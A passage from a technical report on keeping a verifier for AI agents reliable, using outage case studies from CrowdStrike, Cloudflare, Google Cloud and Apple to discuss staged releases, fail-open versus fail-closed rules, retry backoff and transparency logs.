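5. CrowdStrike released the file without stages. Falcon tried to read the 21st value in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list, and crashed Windows.

Falcon's kernel driver loads early when a computer starts, so any of the 8.5 million affected Windows machines could crash again before receiving a corrected file. By 29 July, ten days after the update, the number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike was about 99% of what it had been before. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

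The validator gave little protection because it used the same wrong definition as the rules it was checking. This is a small example of a common-cause failure.

By 27 July, CrowdStrike had a check in its build tools on the number of fields, and had used it to confirm that no other template had the same mismatch. It also changed Falcon to stop reading at the end of the list, and it now tests each field with a specific value. It releases new rules to a small test group and then to wider groups, waiting at each stage, and customers can choose when and where to install them. Releasing in stages is the most general of these fixes because it can limit the spread of a fault that nobody thought to test for.

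### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot-detection file lists "features", the traits that a machine-learning model uses to judge whether a program sent a request. Cloudflare rebuilt the file from a database every five minutes and sent it to its whole network, because people who run malicious bots change their methods quickly.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed database permissions so that one user's bad query would be less likely to affect others. As a side effect, users could see a second set of tables underneath the ones they normally used. The query that built the file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database, so it began to return duplicate rows.

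The proxy, the program that handles each web request, reserved memory for at most 200 features, and about 60 were in use. The new file had more than 200, which crashed the newer version of the proxy. Cloudflare says the number of rows more than doubled, but it must have more than tripled to go from about 60 to over 200.

Engineers were making the permission change gradually, one part of the database at a time, but this did not limit the damage because every file built from an updated part went to the whole network. The gradual change also made the fault harder to understand. The file was rebuilt every five minutes and could be good or bad depending on which part of the database answered the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, since software errors don't usually come and go. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment,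 then failed by coincidence, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:20 | The network begins to fail (Cloudflare's detailed timeline has the first customer errors at 11:28) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects a problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers move two internal services off the failing proxy, which reduces the damage |
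| 13:37 | They concentrate on restoring an older bot-detection file |
| 14:24 | They stop producing and distributing new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services are working again |

The main failure lasted three hours and ten minutes, so the five-minute credentials in the NANDA design would have expired long before it ended. Restarting other services and handling a rush of login attempts took the rest of the afternoon.

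The same file affected sites differently because Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one at the time. The new proxy returned error pages, while the old one produced bot scores of zero, which led some sites to block legitimate visitors. Sites on the old proxy that did not use the scores were not affected.

An agent authority could fail in the same way as the old proxy. A monitor that counts error pages would detect the new proxy's crash, but it could easily miss the old proxy's fault because the software appears to work. If a faulty list made an airline reject Larkspur's agent as unapproved, the airline's logs would show a successful check with a negative result.

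### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Seventeen days later, Cloudflare had another outage, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. It started with an attempt to protect customers against a new vulnerability in React, a popular toolkit for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually releasing a change that increased how much of each request the firewall could inspect, from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte.

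During the release, they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, so they turned it off with a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a firewall rule. The kill switch used a different distribution system, which sent changes to every server within seconds.

Engineers had used the kill switch before, but never on a rule that runs other rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, then tried to read its results, which did not exist. This bug had been in the code for years. From 08:47 UTC, the proxy returned errors for nearly every request to sites that used a common set of firewall rules. Automated alerts went out at 08:50, and engineers had reversed the change across the network by 09:12.

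Sites on the new proxy were unaffected because its code, written separately in another language, did not contain the bug. In November, however, both proxies had failed on the same file, so writing them separately had removed only some of their shared faults, as in the N-version experiments.

After the November outage, Cloudflare listed "more global kill switches" among its remedies. The blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) still supported kill switches but noted that every reliability feature adds complexity and can cause new failures. An agent authority's central switch is also a kill switch, so it can fail in the same way.

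### Cloudflare's changes and the outages of 2026

On 19 December, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) set out a plan to prevent similar outages. Cloudflare already released new software in stages, starting with its employees and then free customers, and its systems automatically withdrew a release if they detected a problem. But configuration changes, such as the bot-detection file and the kill switch, skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds. Cloudflare concluded that such speed was often useful but "rarely necessary".

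Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. According to Cloudflare, most internal configuration changes now go out in stages through a system called Snapstone, which monitors the network and reverses a bad change automatically. If a server cannot read a new file, it keeps using the old one. Some services run as separate copies for separate groups of customers, so a bad change reaches only one group at a time. AI reviewers also enforce coding rules against the programming shortcut that crashed the new proxy in November.

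On 20 February 2026, before the programme was finished, a faulty change made as part of it caused an outage. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will carry traffic for them. Staff had been removing blocks by hand when customers asked, and engineers wrote an automatic task to make this safer. The task was meant to request a list of the blocks awaiting deletion, but its request left out a value, so the server returned every block and the task began to delete them all.

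The task withdrew the blocks gradually, and an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of 4,306, or 25%. The gradual pace limited the damage only because somebody noticed the problem, as no automatic check stopped the task. Repairs took until 23:03, more than four hours after the engineer stopped the task, partly because about 300 blocks had also lost their settings. Cloudflare was building a system to restore earlier settings quickly, but it was not yet in use. Laravel (2026), whose hosting service relied on the addresses, reported an outage of about three hours and 15 minutes, although its own applications and equipment were healthy throughout.

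Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, observed that a known risk remains until its fix is ready, however hard people are working on it. Hochstein also pointed out that deleting old data is always dangerous, because it is hard to be completely sure nobody still uses it. An agent authority would face this danger if it automatically removed inactive agents from its list.

There is little evidence since May. IsDown's *Outage in Cloudflare* (2026) records about ten hours of poor network performance in North America on 1 July. outages.live's *Cloudflare* (2026) lists a partial failure on 17 November in Turnstile, Cloudflare's service for telling people from bots. It also lists a partial outage on 26 November of the dashboard where customers change their settings, during which cached files and security features kept working. Cloudflare wanted this kind of separation, but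 it isn't clear from the reports whether its changes were responsible.

Cloudflare says that the finished work would have prevented both 2025 outages. That is plausible, because both involved configuration that reached the whole network within seconds. But no later incident is known to have involved a similar fault, so the claim remains largely untested. In August, Cloudflare's list of post-mortems showed no outage after May, but it had left out the February outage.

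### Checks on an authority's updates

The table shows what five checks could have done in each case, judging from the companies' accounts.

| Check | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 | Cloudflare, December 2025 | Cloudflare, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat internal data as if it were hostile | Prevented the crash, if Falcon itself had checked | Prevented it | Probably no help, as the command was valid | Prevented it |
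| Test the change in the program that will use it | Prevented it | Prevented it | Prevented it, if tested on the old proxy | Prevented it, with realistic data |
| Release in stages | Limited it | Limited it | Limited it | Already limited it to 25% |
| Keep a last known good version | Shortened it, if Falcon could restore the version after a crash | Prevented most of it | Shortened it | Shortened it |
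| Keep the recovery path independent | Shortened it | Shortened it | Shortened it a little | Already helped, as some customers used the dashboard to restore service |

Suppose an authority sends sites a new list of 50,000 approved agents every day. The airline's software checks the authority's signature, but a signature shows only where the file came from. In all four cases, the error came from inside the company. The software should therefore treat even a signed list as potentially hostile, and check it for duplicates, unreadable entries and an unreasonable size.

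The software could also reject a list that has lost more than, say, 1% of its entries since the day before, until a person confirms the change. Tuber and Trumic describe plans for a similar "circuit breaker" at Cloudflare to stop deletions that are too fast or too broad. When a file breaks one of these limits, the software should reject it and continue running. In November, Cloudflare's proxy detected that the bad file exceeded its limit of 200 features, but then crashed.

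The authority should load the exact file it plans to release into every version of the checking software that sites use. It can then send requests from test agents, including some with revoked credentials. Approved agents should pass and revoked ones should fail, so a list that left out old revocations would be exposed when a revoked agent passed. Tests with invented data may not be enough. Cloudflare used such data before the February outage and missed the fault.

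The first group of sites to receive an update needs to be varied as well as small. If a fault affects a share f of sites, the chance that a random group of m sites contains no affected sites is (1 − f)ᵐ. For a first group of ten sites, or 1% of 1,000, that chance is 4% if the fault affects 28% of sites and 60% if it affects 5%. The authority could reduce this risk by choosing sites with different software versions and settings. Cloudflare often starts with free customers, which protects paying customers but could miss a fault in a feature that only paying customers use.

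If the new list fails, the airline's server should automatically go back to the last version that worked. To recover from a crash like CrowdStrike's, the software would need to record which file it is loading, so that it can skip that file when it restarts. Restoring an older list also readmits any agent that the authority has revoked since then, so the software should store revocations separately and apply them again after restoring the list.

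**Independent recovery.** During the November outage, many Cloudflare customers could not log in to change their settings because the login page used Turnstile, which had also failed. Cloudflare's staff lost time in both 2025 outages because security systems kept them from the tools they needed. An agent authority could easily make the same mistake by using its own credentials to control access to its repair tools. A faulty list would then lock out the people or AI agents trying to correct it.

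A backup route helps only if people know how to use it. During a 2019 outage, Cloudflare's engineers had to use a bypass they had rarely practised with, according to Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019). Cloudflare has since created backup access for 18 important internal services, and it held a drill with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026.

### How long to wait between stages

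Suppose the authority serves 1,000 sites and releases each update to 1%, 10%, 50% and then 100% of them, an hour apart. The number of sites that receive a faulty update depends on how quickly somebody notices the fault and stops the release:

| Time until the authority stops the release | Sites reached |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 |
| 90 minutes | 100 |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 500 |
| More than 3 hours | 1,000 |

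But an urgent block on a rogue agent would also take three hours to reach every site. The agent could still use 990 sites in the first hour, 900 in the second and 500 in the third. That adds up to 2,390 site-hours of exposure, or an average of about two hours and 23 minutes per site.

Suppose that one update in 1,000 contains a fault that blocks every agent, and that the authority notices and reverses it after 30 minutes. Sites would lose 500 site-hours of service if the faulty update went to all of them at once, but five if it went out in stages. Averaged over all updates, staging saves about 0.5 site-hours per update.

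Staging is worthwhile for a routine update, because waiting three hours does almost no harm. For an urgent block, however, it prevents 0.5 site-hours of lost service but adds 2,390 site-hours of exposure. It makes sense only if an hour without any agents is about 4,800 times as bad for a site as an hour with the rogue agent. This could be true if the agent merely sends too many requests, but is very unlikely if it is emptying customers' bank accounts. Staging is more valuable when recovery is slow. If a fault took three hours and ten minutes to fix, like the main part of the November outage, the ratio would fall to about 760.

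Shorter stages are a reasonable compromise. With five minutes between stages, a block would reach every site in 15 minutes, and the average site would wait about 12. In both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages, automated systems detected the problem about three minutes after the first customer errors, so a five-minute stage might have been long enough. However, those failures affected a large part of the network, and errors at 1% of sites would be harder to detect.

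Releasing an update in stages also helps engineers find the cause of errors. If errors rise at the ten sites with the new list and nowhere else, the list is probably the cause, and software can withdraw it before anyone knows what is wrong with it. In November, all of Cloudflare's servers received the bad file together, so engineers could not make this comparison. They began investigating at 11:32 but did not focus on the file until 13:37.

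Very frequent updates are harder to release in stages. If the authority rebuilt its list every five minutes and took three hours to release each version, 36 versions would be on their way to sites at once. This is manageable with good software, and Cloudflare already runs overlapping releases of one of its services. But sending the full list once a day and urgent blocks separately would be simpler.

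### A separate channel for urgent blocks

An authority can release routine updates in slow stages and use a separate channel to send an urgent block to every site within minutes. The urgent channel carries the greatest risk because it skips the stages that would limit an error. People also tend to use it under pressure, and its software may be handling a situation for the first time.

An emergency route that skips staged release can also end up being used for ordinary changes. On 2 July 2019, a single firewall rule with a badly written search pattern overloaded Cloudflare's servers, and visitors to its customers' sites saw error pages, as Cloudflare reported at the time. Firewall rules skipped the normal stages because Cloudflare needed to respond quickly to new threats. The rule that caused the outage was not an emergency measure, but Cloudflare's procedures still allowed it to go everywhere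 at once, according to the report that Surfing Complexity quotes.

Both outages in 2025 followed this pattern. The November file was an automatic refresh, and the December change turned off a tool that had no effect on customers, so either could have waited an hour. CrowdStrike's faulty rules also went through a fast channel for responding to new attacks, and the company's decision to release such rules in stages suggests that they could have waited too.

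An authority should therefore limit what its urgent channel can do. Each message could contain only the identifier of an agent's credential, an instruction to block it, and an expiry time. The channel could not approve agents, change trust anchors or update software. If the authority blocked Larkspur's agent by mistake, the block would lapse after, say, 24 hours unless the authority confirmed it through the routine channel.

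Simple messages are safer but can still cause an outage, as in December, when the outage started with a command to turn off one rule. The authority should therefore use the channel regularly, for example by blocking and unblocking a test agent at every site each day. The test should cover every type of credential, since Cloudflare had used its kill switch many times without trouble before applying it to a type of rule that it could not handle.

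The authority could also limit how many agents one person can block. Suppose one employee can block up to 20 agents an hour, and blocking more requires a second person's approval. A faulty script that tried to block all 50,000 agents would stop at 20. The limit would also slow the response to a real attack by thousands of agents, so the second person has to be available at any hour.

Finally, the urgent channel has to work when the authority needs it. On 25 November 2026, Cloudflare had delays in updating customers' custom lists and the rules that block particular programs, according to outages.live. If an authority sent its blocks through a similar system, a rogue agent could keep working during the delay after the authority had decided to stop it. The authority could also use the daily test to measure how long the block took to reach each site.

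## Deciding what sites do when the verifier cannot be reached

Even a well-run authority will sometimes be unavailable, so each relying site has to decide in advance what its software will do when that happens. "Verifier" here means any service the airline queries for current information about an agent, such as the authority itself, its revocation service, or a company like Cloudflare that checks agents for the airline.

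### Five responses to a missing answer

Suppose Larkspur's agent arrives during an outage. The airline can respond in five ways:

| Response | What the airline does | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Admit (fail open) | Treats the agent as approved | Revoked agents and impostors get in |
| Refuse (fail closed) | Turns the agent away or tells it to come back later | The airline loses honest customers |
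| Use the last cached answer | Applies the result of its last successful check, up to an age limit | It misses any revocation since then |
| Admit with reduced permissions | Lets the agent read pages or reserve a seat, but not finish anything costly | Bad agents can still abuse whatever remains open |
| Ask a second verifier | Sends the same query to another body that it trusts | An attacker who has stolen the second verifier's key can disable the first |

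A site can combine these approaches. Cloudflare now has its software fall back on the last configuration that worked, which it calls "fail stale". If there isn't one, the software fails open or closed, whichever its engineers chose for that service. For bot detection they chose to fail open. In December 2025 Cloudflare said it would probably let customers of some services choose for themselves. That makes sense, because Cloudflare can't easily tell whether a customer's page shows opening hours or pays out money.

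Cached answers help only agents that the airline has seen before. Under the naming scheme proposed in *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026), sites cannot verify new agents while the agents' trust root is offline, so an outage affects new operators most.

A second verifier helps only if the site keeps it running. Cloudflare once used more than one storage provider for Workers KV, a data store behind many of its products. According to Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025), the providers' copies of the data were sometimes inconsistent, so early in 2025 Cloudflare moved to a single provider, knowing this was riskier. That provider failed in June. Two agent verifiers could also disagree, in which case the safest rule is to treat an agent as revoked if either has revoked it.

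### Unreachable, slow and wrong verifiers

On 12 November 2020, applications on many Macs took a very long time to open. When a user opens an application, macOS may check with an Apple server whether Apple has revoked the developer's certificate. If the Mac is offline, or something blocks the route to the server, macOS skips the check and opens the application. This time the server was reachable but extremely slow, so the Macs kept waiting, as *Does Apple really log every app you run?* (2020) explains. Users found that their applications would open if they disconnected from the internet.

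According to Apple's incident report, in Mozilla's *Apple* (2020), the problem lasted from 11:54 to 13:43 Pacific time and affected about 60% of traffic. The problem was in the network that delivered the answers, while the system that produced them was healthy. Apple's first alert came after 52 minutes, because its monitoring did not cover every region properly.

Apple said that a separate mistake had stopped Macs from storing the answers, as quoted in iPhone in Canada's *Apple Responds to macOS Privacy Concerns*. Apple fixed this by letting Macs keep them longer, apparently for half a day instead of five minutes, as the developer Jeff Johnson noted in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020). The drawback is that a Mac may keep opening an application for half a day after Apple revokes the application's certificate.

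Apple also promised "strong protections against server failure" within a year. It added outside delivery networks by early 2021, but by September 2023 it had removed the promise from its support page, according to *Apple Memory Holes OCSP Preference* (2023). The current version of Apple's *Safely open apps on your Mac* describes only a different check, for known malware, as resilient to server failures.

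A slow verifier can do more damage to a website than one that is down. Suppose 50 agents a second visit the airline's site and each check normally takes 0.05 seconds. On average, 2.5 requests are waiting. If each check takes 30 seconds, 1,500 are waiting, and a server that can handle only 500 requests at once would stop responding to everyone, including people using ordinary browsers. A time limit of one second per check would keep the number waiting to about 50 or fewer. After a run of failures, the airline's software should stop sending routine checks and apply its outage rule immediately, while sending an occasional test query to see whether the verifier has recovered.

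Time limits do not catch wrong answers, which can arrive promptly. In November 2025, sites that blocked bots turned real people away because Cloudflare's older software gave every visitor a score of zero. Zero is meant to show that Cloudflare has not computed a score, but a rule that blocks every score below some threshold treats it as a sign of a bot. A verifier should therefore report "unknown" as a separate status, not as a number on the same scale, and sites that receive it should apply their outage rule.

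The airline could also test the verifier every minute by submitting two credentials of its own, one valid and one revoked. If the verifier rejects the valid one or approves the revoked one, the airline should treat the verifier as unavailable. This is a better test than watching for a sudden rise in rejections, which might equally be caused by an attack by thousands of impostors.

### Google Cloud and Cloudflare on 12 June 2025

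Google Cloud passes requests to its services through a program called Service Control, which checks that each is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google's incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), explains how it failed. On 29 May Google added a quota check, releasing the code region by region, but the code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, so the staged release did not test it. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, someone added such a policy with blank fields. The policy spread worldwide within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

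Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40, though the largest regions took longer to recover. Google promised to split Service Control into separate modules and make it fail open, so requests can still go through when a check fails.

Failing open is a good idea for quota checks, since at worst some customers exceed their allowance for a few hours. It would be dangerous for authorisation checks, because strangers could reach customers' data. Google did not distinguish between the two in its promise, but separate modules would at least make it possible to fail open on quotas alone.

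Seven minutes after Google's fault began, Cloudflare's staff saw devices failing to register. The cause was a failure in Workers KV, whose one remaining outside storage provider had gone down. *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) does not name the provider, but the timing suggests Google. About 90% of requests to Workers KV failed, and most of the rest succeeded because their answers were cached. The outage lasted about two and a half hours.

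Cloudflare's products responded differently:

- **Access**, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, failed closed. Every login that depended on a person's identity failed. Logins with machine credentials, such as service tokens and certificates, kept working. That is encouraging for agents, which would use credentials of this kind.
- **Gateway**, which filters employees' internet traffic, also failed closed, so that nobody could get around their employer's rules. After 77 minutes engineers began changing it to work without the rules that needed identity information.
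- **Turnstile** failed partly open. It gives each visitor who passes its bot test a token, which the website then asks Cloudflare to confirm. Cloudflare turned off the failing part of this process so that visitors could continue. An attacker could then have used a valid token more than once, but a bot still had to pass the test to get one.

Turnstile's compromise was reasonable for an ordinary web page, but less so for a payment. *OpenAgenet / OAN Yellow Paper* (2026), a design for agent identity, covers almost the same situation. If a service cannot tell whether someone has already used a one-time number, it should refuse high-risk operations. It may continue with low-risk ones in a degraded mode if it does not present this as full verification. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a later document on the same system, lets sites display old records marked with their age, but requires them to reject or suspend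 high-risk actions they cannot verify. The airline still has to decide which of its actions are high-risk.

### A decision rule for each action

Let b be the share of requests during an outage that come from bad agents, meaning those the verifier would have rejected. Let L be the airline's loss from refusing an honest request, and H its loss from admitting a bad one. The average loss per request is:

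refuse everyone = (1 − b) × L

admit everyone = b × H

Admitting everyone is cheaper when b is less than L / (L + H).

The losses in these three examples are invented but plausible. Refusing a fare search costs an airline 10 cents in lost sales, while allowing a bad one costs a cent of server time. Refusing a ticket purchase costs the airline €10 of profit, while accepting one made with a stolen card costs €300. Refusing a customer's €2,000 transfer costs a bank €5 in support calls, while making a fraudulent one costs the full €2,000.

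| Action | Admit if the bad share is below | Loss per 1,000 requests, 1% bad | Loss per 1,000 requests, 10% bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | 91% | Refuse €99, admit €0.10 | Refuse €90, admit €1 |
| Buy a ticket | 3.2% | Refuse €9,900, admit €3,000 | Refuse €9,000, admit €30,000 |
| Move money | 0.25% | Refuse €4,950, admit €20,000 | Refuse €4,500, admit €200,000 |

Sites should fail open for reading and fail closed for moving money at either level of abuse. The ticket is the hard case because the right choice depends on b, which the airline cannot measure while the verifier is down.

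Reduced permissions largely solve this problem. The airline can reserve the seat immediately and issue the ticket once the verifier recovers. Suppose a reservation costs the airline an average of €1 per honest customer, because a few give up, and €3 per bad agent, because the seat is briefly off sale. The loss per 1,000 requests is then €1,020 with 1% bad agents and €1,200 with 10%, far less than the loss from refusing or admitting everyone. The airline would also need to limit unverified reservations on each flight, or an attacker could reserve every seat.

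The same rule gives an age limit for cached answers. Suppose the authority revokes ten of its 50,000 agents a day, and each revoked agent sends 100 times as many requests as an honest one. Among agents last checked successfully six hours ago, about 0.5% of requests would come from agents revoked since then. That share is low enough for selling tickets but too high for moving money. With answers one hour old, it falls to about 0.08%, which is acceptable for both.

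### Attackers who cause the outage

If sites fail open, a thief with a revoked credential has a reason to take the verifier offline. Suppose it costs €20,000 to keep the authority down for three hours, and the thief can steal €50 from each site that fails open. The attack is then profitable only if more than 400 sites fail open. Each site that does so makes an attack on all the others a little more likely, but has no reason to count this in its own L and H.

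Failing closed attracts other attackers. A blackmailer could threaten to shut every honest agent out of 1,000 sites, and a competitor of Larkspur might want Larkspur's agents to stop working. Reserving seats and using recent cached answers reduce the reward for both kinds of attack.

An attacker can sometimes defeat a check without attacking the verifier itself. On a Mac, blocking the connection to Apple's server is enough, as The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2020) explains.

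With Web Bot Auth it could be even easier, because the agent's own request supplies the address of its key directory. An impostor could give the address of a server that never answers, and if the airline failed open at this step, it would admit the impostor. The airline should never admit an agent as verified without a key from the directory or a stored copy.

### Sites that switched away from Cloudflare

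During Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025, some customers changed their DNS records to send visitors straight to their own servers. Others could not, because they were unable to reach Cloudflare's control panel or also used Cloudflare for DNS. Switching restored service but removed Cloudflare's filtering of malicious requests, so the sites that switched in effect failed open on every check Cloudflare did for them.

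Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, that several prominent sites seemed to have bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours, though the main outage lasted just over three. One reason may be that some sites waited hours or even a day before switching back. Hicks reports this delay in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*, based on measurements by the monitoring company ThousandEyes, and says the sites probably wanted to be sure that Cloudflare was stable.

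Turner warned that criminals watching a shop could see from its DNS records that the protection was gone and launch attacks that Cloudflare would normally have stopped. One company he worked with had a huge increase in log entries and was still trying to separate attacks from noise. He did not report any confirmed break-in, so the extent of any damage is unknown.

He advised sites that had switched to examine their logs for the period and look for intruders who had stayed after the protection returned. Nicole Scott of the security company Replica Cyber suggested that they also ask:

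- which protections they had turned off, and for how long
- who had approved the emergency changes
- whether staff had moved work to personal devices or unapproved services
- whether anyone had set up new accounts or connections "just for now", and when they would remove them

An airline that relies on Cloudflare to verify agents should have its own signature-checking software ready in case Cloudflare cannot be reached. Without that software, the airline could still show fares during an outage, but it should stop selling tickets to agents until the checks are working again.

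### Retry surges after recovery

A verifier can fail again as it recovers, because all the waiting sites query it at once. Suppose it normally gets 1,000 queries a second and can handle 2,000. After a 30-minute outage, 1.8 million queries have gone unanswered. If the sites still need all the answers, the verifier takes another 30 minutes to clear the backlog, since new queries use half its capacity. If the sites retry every unanswered query once a second, the verifier gets 1.8 million queries a second and may answer hardly any of them.

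When copies of Google's Service Control restarted together in its larger regions, they overloaded the database they all needed, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Cloudflare had a similar problem in November 2025, when a backlog of login attempts made its control panel hard to use from 14:40 to 15:30, after engineers had fixed the original fault. Hartman and Desai report that Cloudflare deliberately dropped some requests during the June outage to reduce the load. It then began building a tool to bring services back a few at a time.

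The usual remedy, which Service Control lacked, is randomised exponential backoff. After each failure the software waits about twice as long as before, up to a limit, and adds a random delay so that different machines do not retry at the same time. In the example, spreading the 1.8 million queries evenly over five minutes would reduce the rate to 6,000 a second. This is still three times what the verifier can handle, so sites also need to send fewer queries. They can drop queries for agents that have left, and download one revocation list instead of asking about each agent separately. If each of the 1,000 sites fetched one list at a random moment in the five minutes, the verifier would get three or four requests a second.

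When the verifier returns, the airline should also check its reserved tickets first, and then everything else it admitted on cached answers during the outage.

### Rehearsing the loss of the verifier

Hicks advises companies to set clear criteria for switching away from a provider and to test the switch regularly. In November, the first large wave of switching coincided with Cloudflare's public announcement, which suggests that many sites were waiting for confirmation. Confirmation can take a long time. Google's first public report came about an hour after the crashes began, because its status page had failed too.

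The airline can rehearse on a copy of its website, and then on one live server at a quiet time:

1. Block the connection to the verifier. Check that fare searches work, ticket purchases become reservations and refunds wait.
2. Restore the connection but delay every answer by 30 seconds. Pages for human visitors should load as quickly as before.
3. On the copy only, replace the verifier with one that approves everyone, and then with one that rejects everyone. Measure how long the airline's test credentials take to expose the fault.
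4. Bring the real verifier back and count the queries that the airline sends in the first minute.

A short rehearsal can be misleading. If the airline stores operators' keys for a day, blocking the verifier for ten minutes may have no visible effect. The airline should first delete the stored keys from the test server, or run the test for more than a day.

A site should also test its emergency controls while the verifier is blocked. Cloudflare has an emergency override for disconnecting WARP, the program that links employees' devices to its network. In June 2025 the override did not work because it depended on Workers KV, which had failed.

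## Detecting credentials that should not have been issued

A credential that the authority should never have issued still passes the airline's checks, and the authority's own records are not enough to find it. An intruder who can use the signing key may also be able to alter the records, as the DigiNotar intruder did. A thief who has copied the key can sign credentials on another computer, so they never appear in the authority's records. An authority that issued a credential by mistake also has a reason to hide the error, because admitting it would be embarrassing.

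A transparency log lets outsiders check issued credentials for themselves. It is a public record that the operator can add to but not change. If the airline rejects every credential that lacks proof of logging, a thief with the authority's key has to log each forgery before using it, and Larkspur can find any that carry its name. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes this design for website certificates.

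### A tree of hashes

A Merkle tree lets the airline check one entry without downloading every entry, as it would have to if the operator published a signed list of all credentials. The log hashes each entry to get a short fingerprint, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one fingerprint, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root.

Take a log with four credentials, A, B, C and D, where C is Larkspur's. Real logs use the hash function SHA-256, but a toy version is easier to follow by hand. Suppose the four entries have the hashes 12, 7, 30 and 21. To combine two hashes, add three times the left one to seven times the right one and keep the last two digits:

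- A and B: 3 × 12 + 7 × 7 = 85
- C and D: 3 × 30 + 7 × 21 = 237, which becomes 37
- Root: 3 × 85 + 7 × 37 = 514, which becomes 14

The operator signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. This statement is the signed tree head.

To prove that C is in the log, the operator sends the airline an inclusion proof, which here is the numbers 21 and 85. The airline hashes C itself to get 30, combines 30 with 21 to get 37, and combines 85 with 37 to get 14, which matches the signed root. If someone had replaced C with an entry whose hash was 31, the root would have been 35.

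A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Before D joined, the log had three entries and its root was 65, the last two digits of 3 × 85 + 7 × 30 = 465. The operator sends 85, 30 and 21. A checker combines the first two to get the old root, 65, and then uses all three to get the new root, 14. With the toy function, anyone could find false numbers that give both roots by doing a little arithmetic, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-256.

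Inclusion and consistency proofs stay small because doubling the number of entries adds only one hash. A tree with 24 levels of pairing holds up to 16.8 million entries, so proving inclusion in a log of 10 million credentials takes at most 24 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 768 bytes. A consistency proof takes at most 25 hashes.

### The promise and the monitor

The log immediately returns a signed timestamp so that the authority doesn't have to wait for a new tree each time it issues a credential. The timestamp is the log operator's promise to add the entry within a set time, called the maximum merge delay. The airline can check the timestamp with the log's public key, without contacting the log, so a log outage can delay new credentials but doesn't affect existing ones. But the log's key becomes another trust anchor, and a forger can use a credential for up to the maximum merge delay before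 it appears in the log for others to see.

Somebody also has to read the log. A monitor repeats these steps:

1. Fetch the latest signed tree head and check its signature.
2. Download the new entries.
3. Confirm that the old and new entries together give the signed root.
4. Look for the names it is watching, and raise an alarm if an entry is unexpected.

Only the fourth step finds a forged credential. Laurie and colleagues state that logs do not detect wrongly issued certificates themselves and depend on interested parties to look for them.

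### Different histories for different people

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the log. Suppose the operator shows the airline a tree with root 35, in which a forgery has replaced C, and shows Larkspur the original tree, with root 14. Larkspur would never see the forgery. Both roots have valid signatures, and every proof works within its own tree.

The deception fails if the airline and Larkspur compare their signed tree heads. Two heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the operator cheated. Laurie and colleagues wanted everyone who uses a log to exchange tree heads in this way, which they called gossip, but left the method to a later document.

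Independent witnesses are a more organised solution. Each witness stores the last tree head it signed, requests a consistency proof, and countersigns the new head only if the proof shows that the new tree extends the old one. The airline and Larkspur ignore any head without enough countersignatures.

Suppose there are w witnesses, f of them are dishonest, and a head needs t countersignatures. An honest witness signs only one of two conflicting histories, while a dishonest one may sign both, so the operator can collect at most w + f signatures. It needs 2t. The attack is therefore impossible if:

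2t > w + f

With five witnesses, requiring three signatures works only if all five are honest, but requiring four works even if two are dishonest. But a log that needs four signatures can't publish a usable head when two witnesses are down.

A witness might not read the log's entries, so an operator could get a head countersigned and then withhold an embarrassing entry. A mirror prevents this by keeping and publishing a full copy of the log.

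### Certificate Transparency in 2026

Chrome accepts a public website certificate only if it comes with promises from two logs to record it, or three if the certificate lasts more than 180 days. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires at least two different organisations to run those logs, so an authority cannot rely entirely on its own log. A copy of Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs, because it could otherwise reject good certificates from newer logs missing from its list.

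Since 15 June 2026, Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) has also required authorities to log a precertificate before they issue the certificate. A precertificate has the same contents as the certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.

Two colluding log operators could still sign promises to publish a certificate and never do so. Hardenize's *Chrome Removes One Google Log Requirement from CT Policy* points out that submitting test certificates to a log reveals faults but not malice. Chrome has therefore audited these promises since March 2021. According to Acer's *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (2025), Chrome's engineers also check that each log is available 99% of the time and that its tree is consistent.

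According to Feisty Duck's *Waiting for Static CT Logs*, many logs held more than two billion certificates, and their size caused constant database and storage problems. Cloudflare, DigiCert, Google, Let's Encrypt and Sectigo ran most of the logs. All but Cloudflare also issue certificates, and Cloudflare plans to, so the authorities are largely checking one another.

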